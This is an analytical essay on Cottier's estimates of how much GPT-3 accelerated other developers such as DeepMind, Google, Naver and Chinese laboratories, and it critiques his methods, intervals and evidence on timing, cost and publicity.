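Cottier investigated how models, code and ideas spread from one AI developer to another. He studied GPT-3 and eight other language models in detail, using published papers, an existing database of AI systems and correspondence with researchers. For each model he recorded when the developer finished it, how much computation it took, what that computation cost and how many people built it. Many of the entries are his own estimates.

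Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text one piece at a time, uses all its parameters for each prediction, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. It must also have been trained on enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and training computation. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so a model trained with about a third as many can qualify. Two of the nine models, Huawei's PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent research group EleutherAI, did not meet this definition. Cottier kept them because they looked like failed attempts to build such a model.

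The evidence on the counterfactual is much thinner than the database. It consists of trends in computing power, the publicity around GPT-3, and comments from three people who had worked on large language models: Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, and an unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory.

### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier first estimated when people following the field in early 2020 would have expected a model like GPT-3 to appear. He used three methods and took a weighted average of the results.

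| Method | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of that trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 10.9 |

For the first method, Cottier extended the trend in training computation until it reached GPT-3's level. A commenter in the forum thread *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* argued that a new model should be compared with the expected trend, not with a single earlier model. That is sensible, but the estimate depends heavily on which systems define the trend. Cottier drew five trend lines, which reached GPT-3's level 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after the GPT-3 paper. He gave the most weight to the 17-month line, which used only language models, and the weighted average was 25 months.

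He acknowledged that an average trend is a poor guide to the most expensive models, and he designed the second method to allow for this. Language models often used about ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, so he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's level. That date was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. The third figure comes from the unnamed researcher, who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner.

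Cottier rounded the total to 11 months and gave a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17. The total depends heavily on which methods are included, falling to about 5 months without the first and rising to about 20 without the second. Even the 75-month line, which has only 3 percent of the total weight, adds 1.7 months. Cottier left that line out when he measured how much the five lines differed, but he kept it in the average.

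The interval is also too narrow. The other four lines had a standard deviation of about 10 months, and Cottier used 10 months either side as the 90 percent range for each method. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side of the mean covers about 68 percent of cases. Covering 90 percent takes about 16 months either side, which would widen the combined interval to roughly 1 to 21 months. The wider interval still assumes that the three methods' errors are unrelated, but the first two use the same trend. Cottier noted this overlap and said that his interval should probably be wider.

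### Why early does not mean hurried

GPT-3 could have come 11 months early without changing any rival's schedule. If it led DeepMind to train a comparable model in December 2020 instead of February 2021, it hurried DeepMind by two months. If DeepMind would otherwise have waited until April 2022, GPT-3 hurried it by 16 months. GPT-3 would have been 11 months early in either case. Cottier thought it came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for the computation before others were, but that doesn't explain when rivals trained their own models.

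He nevertheless started from the 11 months when estimating the effect on Google and DeepMind, then lowered the figure to six months. He lowered it because Turc considered GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising, and because leading developers had been taking more interest in this kind of model since 2018, which the trends did not fully capture. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either laboratory had been planning.

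This reasoning is somewhat circular. The unnamed researcher's remark was about how much GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories. Cottier used it to estimate how early GPT-3 was, then used that estimate to judge the same speed-up. He pointed out that the remark had only a small weight, but it was the only one of the three inputs that directly addressed the counterfactual.

Cottier also estimated that, if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have needed the same six months, with the same interval, to discover a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. The two estimates are hard to reconcile for the model itself. DeepMind finished Gopher, the first better model in his database, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If GPT-3 had saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have taken until about June 2021, 13 months after the paper.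 Another laboratory might have found the scaling laws within six months, since that takes much smaller experiments, but Cottier identified no rival that was close to a full-sized model.

None of these estimates is in dollars, but the trend for language models allows a rough conversion into computing power. Their training computation was growing about 6.3-fold a year, so moving every project forward by six months would multiply the computation used to train a typical notable model at any given date by about 2.5. The 1-to-18-month interval corresponds to multiples from 1.2 to 16. Spending would rise by less, because chips were also improving.

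### DeepMind and Gopher

DeepMind is the best case for checking the guess because Irving, who joined from OpenAI in October 2019, was involved and described what happened. He told Cottier that the team behind Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for AI safety research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

On this account, GPT-3 may have helped DeepMind's researchers get more chips or staff from managers who had been less convinced, but it did not give the researchers the idea. Irving had first-hand knowledge, but he did not estimate the effect in months or make clear whether it came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the later publicity.

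Gopher's dates are consistent with his account but don't prove it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, about 38 days, in November and December 2020. The model has 280 billion parameters and took nearly twice as much computation as GPT-3. Training therefore began at least five months after the GPT-3 paper, which would have been long enough to plan the whole project from the beginning. When Meta later copied GPT-3, it had a trained model 78 days after starting the project, though by then it could use published software and two years of other developers' experience.

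Gopher was also ahead of the trend by Cottier's 11-month estimate, under which a model like GPT-3 was expected in April 2021. DeepMind had a larger one four months before that. We would expect this if GPT-3 had hurried DeepMind, but also if both laboratories had the money and chips to move faster than the trend, in which case the two models had a common cause. By the second method alone, which put the expected date at July 2020, Gopher was late.

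DeepMind did not announce Gopher until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Dating DeepMind's response by that announcement would make it appear to have taken 18 months instead of seven. The delay in announcing Gopher also weakens one of Cottier's arguments. He noted that no other developer publicised a GPT-3-like model for a year after GPT-3, and took this as a sign that no rival had been about to produce one independently. But Gopher existed, unannounced, for five of those months. Another laboratory could have kept a similar project secret, or dropped it after OpenAI published first.

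Cottier estimated that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published the paper four months sooner than it did. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper, and described the strain of waiting when somebody else might publish first. This shows that OpenAI took the risk of being beaten to publication seriously, but it is weak evidence that a rival was close, because OpenAI's staff could not see inside other laboratories.

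### The paper or the publicity

OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, published on 23 January 2020, implied that a much larger model would be predictably better. Rivals could read it months before the GPT-3 paper, which confirmed this with such a model in May, and the examples that users posted in July.

OpenAI had tried to keep the May paper quiet. Shevlane found that it was written to avoid hype and discussed the model's weaknesses. Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, recalled that the paper came without a blog post and drew "remarkably little interest from researchers". Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2 percent of their peak until 11 July, then peaked in the week of 19–25 July. The Twitter posts that spread most widely showed GPT-3 writing working code.

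Laboratories should have started to respond by June 2020 if the information in the papers was enough, but not until late July or August if they needed the publicity. Gopher's training began more than three months after the July posts, so DeepMind had time to react to either the papers or the publicity. A June 2020 document in which DeepMind's language researchers asked for chips would suggest that they were responding to the paper, while an August request that mentioned the Twitter examples would suggest that they were responding to the publicity.

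The two are also harder to separate than the dates suggest, because the July examples contained information too. Gwern urged readers to look at samples of GPT-3's writing, arguing that standard benchmarks missed many of the things it could do. A specialist could therefore have learned something from the posts that was not obvious from the paper.

Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that made developing GPT-3-like models easier or more likely, ahead of donated computing power and free software. But he was very uncertain whether publicity had strongly influenced the leading laboratories. He could not tell whether any speed-up there came from inside knowledge, the paper, the hype or a combination. At least two developers at leading laboratories had told him informally that news sometimes leaked between the laboratories, though he kept no record of the conversations. If DeepMind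 or Google knew about GPT-3 before May 2020, neither the paper nor the publicity marks the start of their reaction.

Whether rivals reacted to the GPT-3 paper alone or to examples of the model's output matters to a developer trying to avoid a race. If the paper was enough to hurry them, OpenAI gained little by publishing it quietly, but if the examples hurried them, restricting access for longer would have delayed the reaction.

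### The Korean and Chinese models

The South Korean internet company Naver was the first other developer to make a GPT-3-like model public, announcing HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes HyperCLOVA as a Korean variant of GPT-3 with 82 billion parameters. It examines questions that the GPT-3 paper had covered less, such as how well the approach worked in a language other than English. GPT-3 clearly shaped the design, but it is harder to say whether Naver would otherwise have spent the money on a different large model or not built one at all.

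*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Four of them show how far developers got towards GPT-3's scale of 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Computation compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUG | April 2021 | Alibaba | 27 billion | 12% |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 22% |
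| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 112% |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | 100% |

Parameter counts have much the same weakness as announced budgets. Huawei had a model larger than GPT-3 within 11 months, but stopped training it after about a fifth of GPT-3's computation. Alibaba's M6-10T, released in October 2021, has 10 trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time, and training it took less than 2 percent of GPT-3's computation. No Chinese model in the sample matched GPT-3's training computation until Yuan 1.0, more than 16 months after the GPT-3 paper.

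Even the computation figures need checking. The 100 percent for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is based on Baidu researchers' estimate. Elsewhere, Ding and Xiao list a figure for the same model that would be only 13 percent of GPT-3's computation, too little for a GPT-3-like model, although Cottier counted it as one.

Chinese laboratories had a reason to react to GPT-3 besides its capabilities. OpenAI did not offer access in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this caused anxiety there about being shut out of the new technology. GPT-3 also made up a larger share of Google searches in China than anywhere else, about three times the share in South Korea, which came second. But Google Search is blocked in China, so the few people who use it there are probably unusually interested in foreign technology.

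Some of the capacity for these projects existed before GPT-3. Three state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab, Peng Cheng Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, paid for or helped to build many of the models, and they were founded in 2017 and 2018. GPT-3 may have changed what they worked on without changing how much money they had. To find out, a researcher would need their budgets for 2019 to 2021, broken down by project.

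### Who could afford to respond

Computing power was the main obstacle for those who wanted to follow OpenAI. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including the experiments that led up to it. He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model built over the next two years came from companies with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with partners. On average, the computing for such a project cost about 16 times as much as the salaries.

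Some developers had to scale back for lack of resources. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. Huawei may have stopped training PanGu-α early because it lacked time, lacked money or hit a technical fault, and Cottier thought these three explanations about equally likely. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it for free, but the model it managed to train used only a sixth as much computation as GPT-3. Counting finished GPT-3-like models therefore understates how many organisations GPT-3 encouraged to try.

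Expertise was the second obstacle. Training a model across hundreds of chips requires engineers who can find faults at that scale, and few people had done it. Sid Black, the lead contributor to EleutherAI's model, estimated a 40–50 percent chance that his team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, because the team never got to attempt the full run.

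The obstacles to copying GPT-3 shrank with time. Meta released its copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier estimated that its final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of the cost of GPT-3's, largely because of better chips. If costs had fallen steadily over those two years, a $10 million run would have cost about $6 million six months later. Bringing a project forward can therefore increase spending, since a rival that trained the same model six months sooner would have paid about $4 million more. But much of the fall came with a single new generation of chips, and developers often use cheaper computing to train a larger model instead of saving the money.

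OpenAI let users send text to GPT-3 but not download it, and part of the later spending was a reaction to that restriction. Meta's researchers complained that such restrictions held back work on the models' faults. BigScience, an international research project, gave a similar reason for releasing BLOOM, which it trained on a French supercomputer with €3 million in support from public research bodies. Letting anyone download GPT-3 might have given Meta and BigScience less reason to build their own models, while giving other rivals a quicker start.

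### Later testimony from DeepMind and Google

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. His estimate therefore depends heavily on what their leaders believed before May 2020.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes conversations after ChatGPT's release in which Hassabis explained why he had doubted language models. He had thought that a system could not understand the physical world from text alone and would have to act in it. He had also expected human behaviour to be far too varied for the words on the internet to capture. He came to think he had been wrong on both points.

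If the head of DeepMind was that sceptical in early 2020, GPT-3 could have changed the laboratory's plans more, and the estimate of six months may be too low. *Book review*, a post about the book on the forum LessWrong, likewise concluded that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. According to Irving, however, DeepMind's researchers were already scaling up their models before the GPT-3 paper, which suggests a smaller effect. Both accounts could be true if the researchers and their chief executive disagreed. But Hassabis was speaking in hindsight, and in these remarks he neither dated his change of mind nor connected it with GPT-3.

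Google was already paying for very large training runs before the GPT-3 paper appeared. Training its chatbot Meena, which it described four months earlier, in January 2020, took about a third as much computation as training GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Meena, predicted in a memo that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. But GPT-3's success did not persuade Google's executives to release a chatbot.

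It is less clear whether, or when, they would have paid for a model that took three times as much compute to train as Meena. Turc told Cottier that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but she could not say whether Google would have made it a priority.
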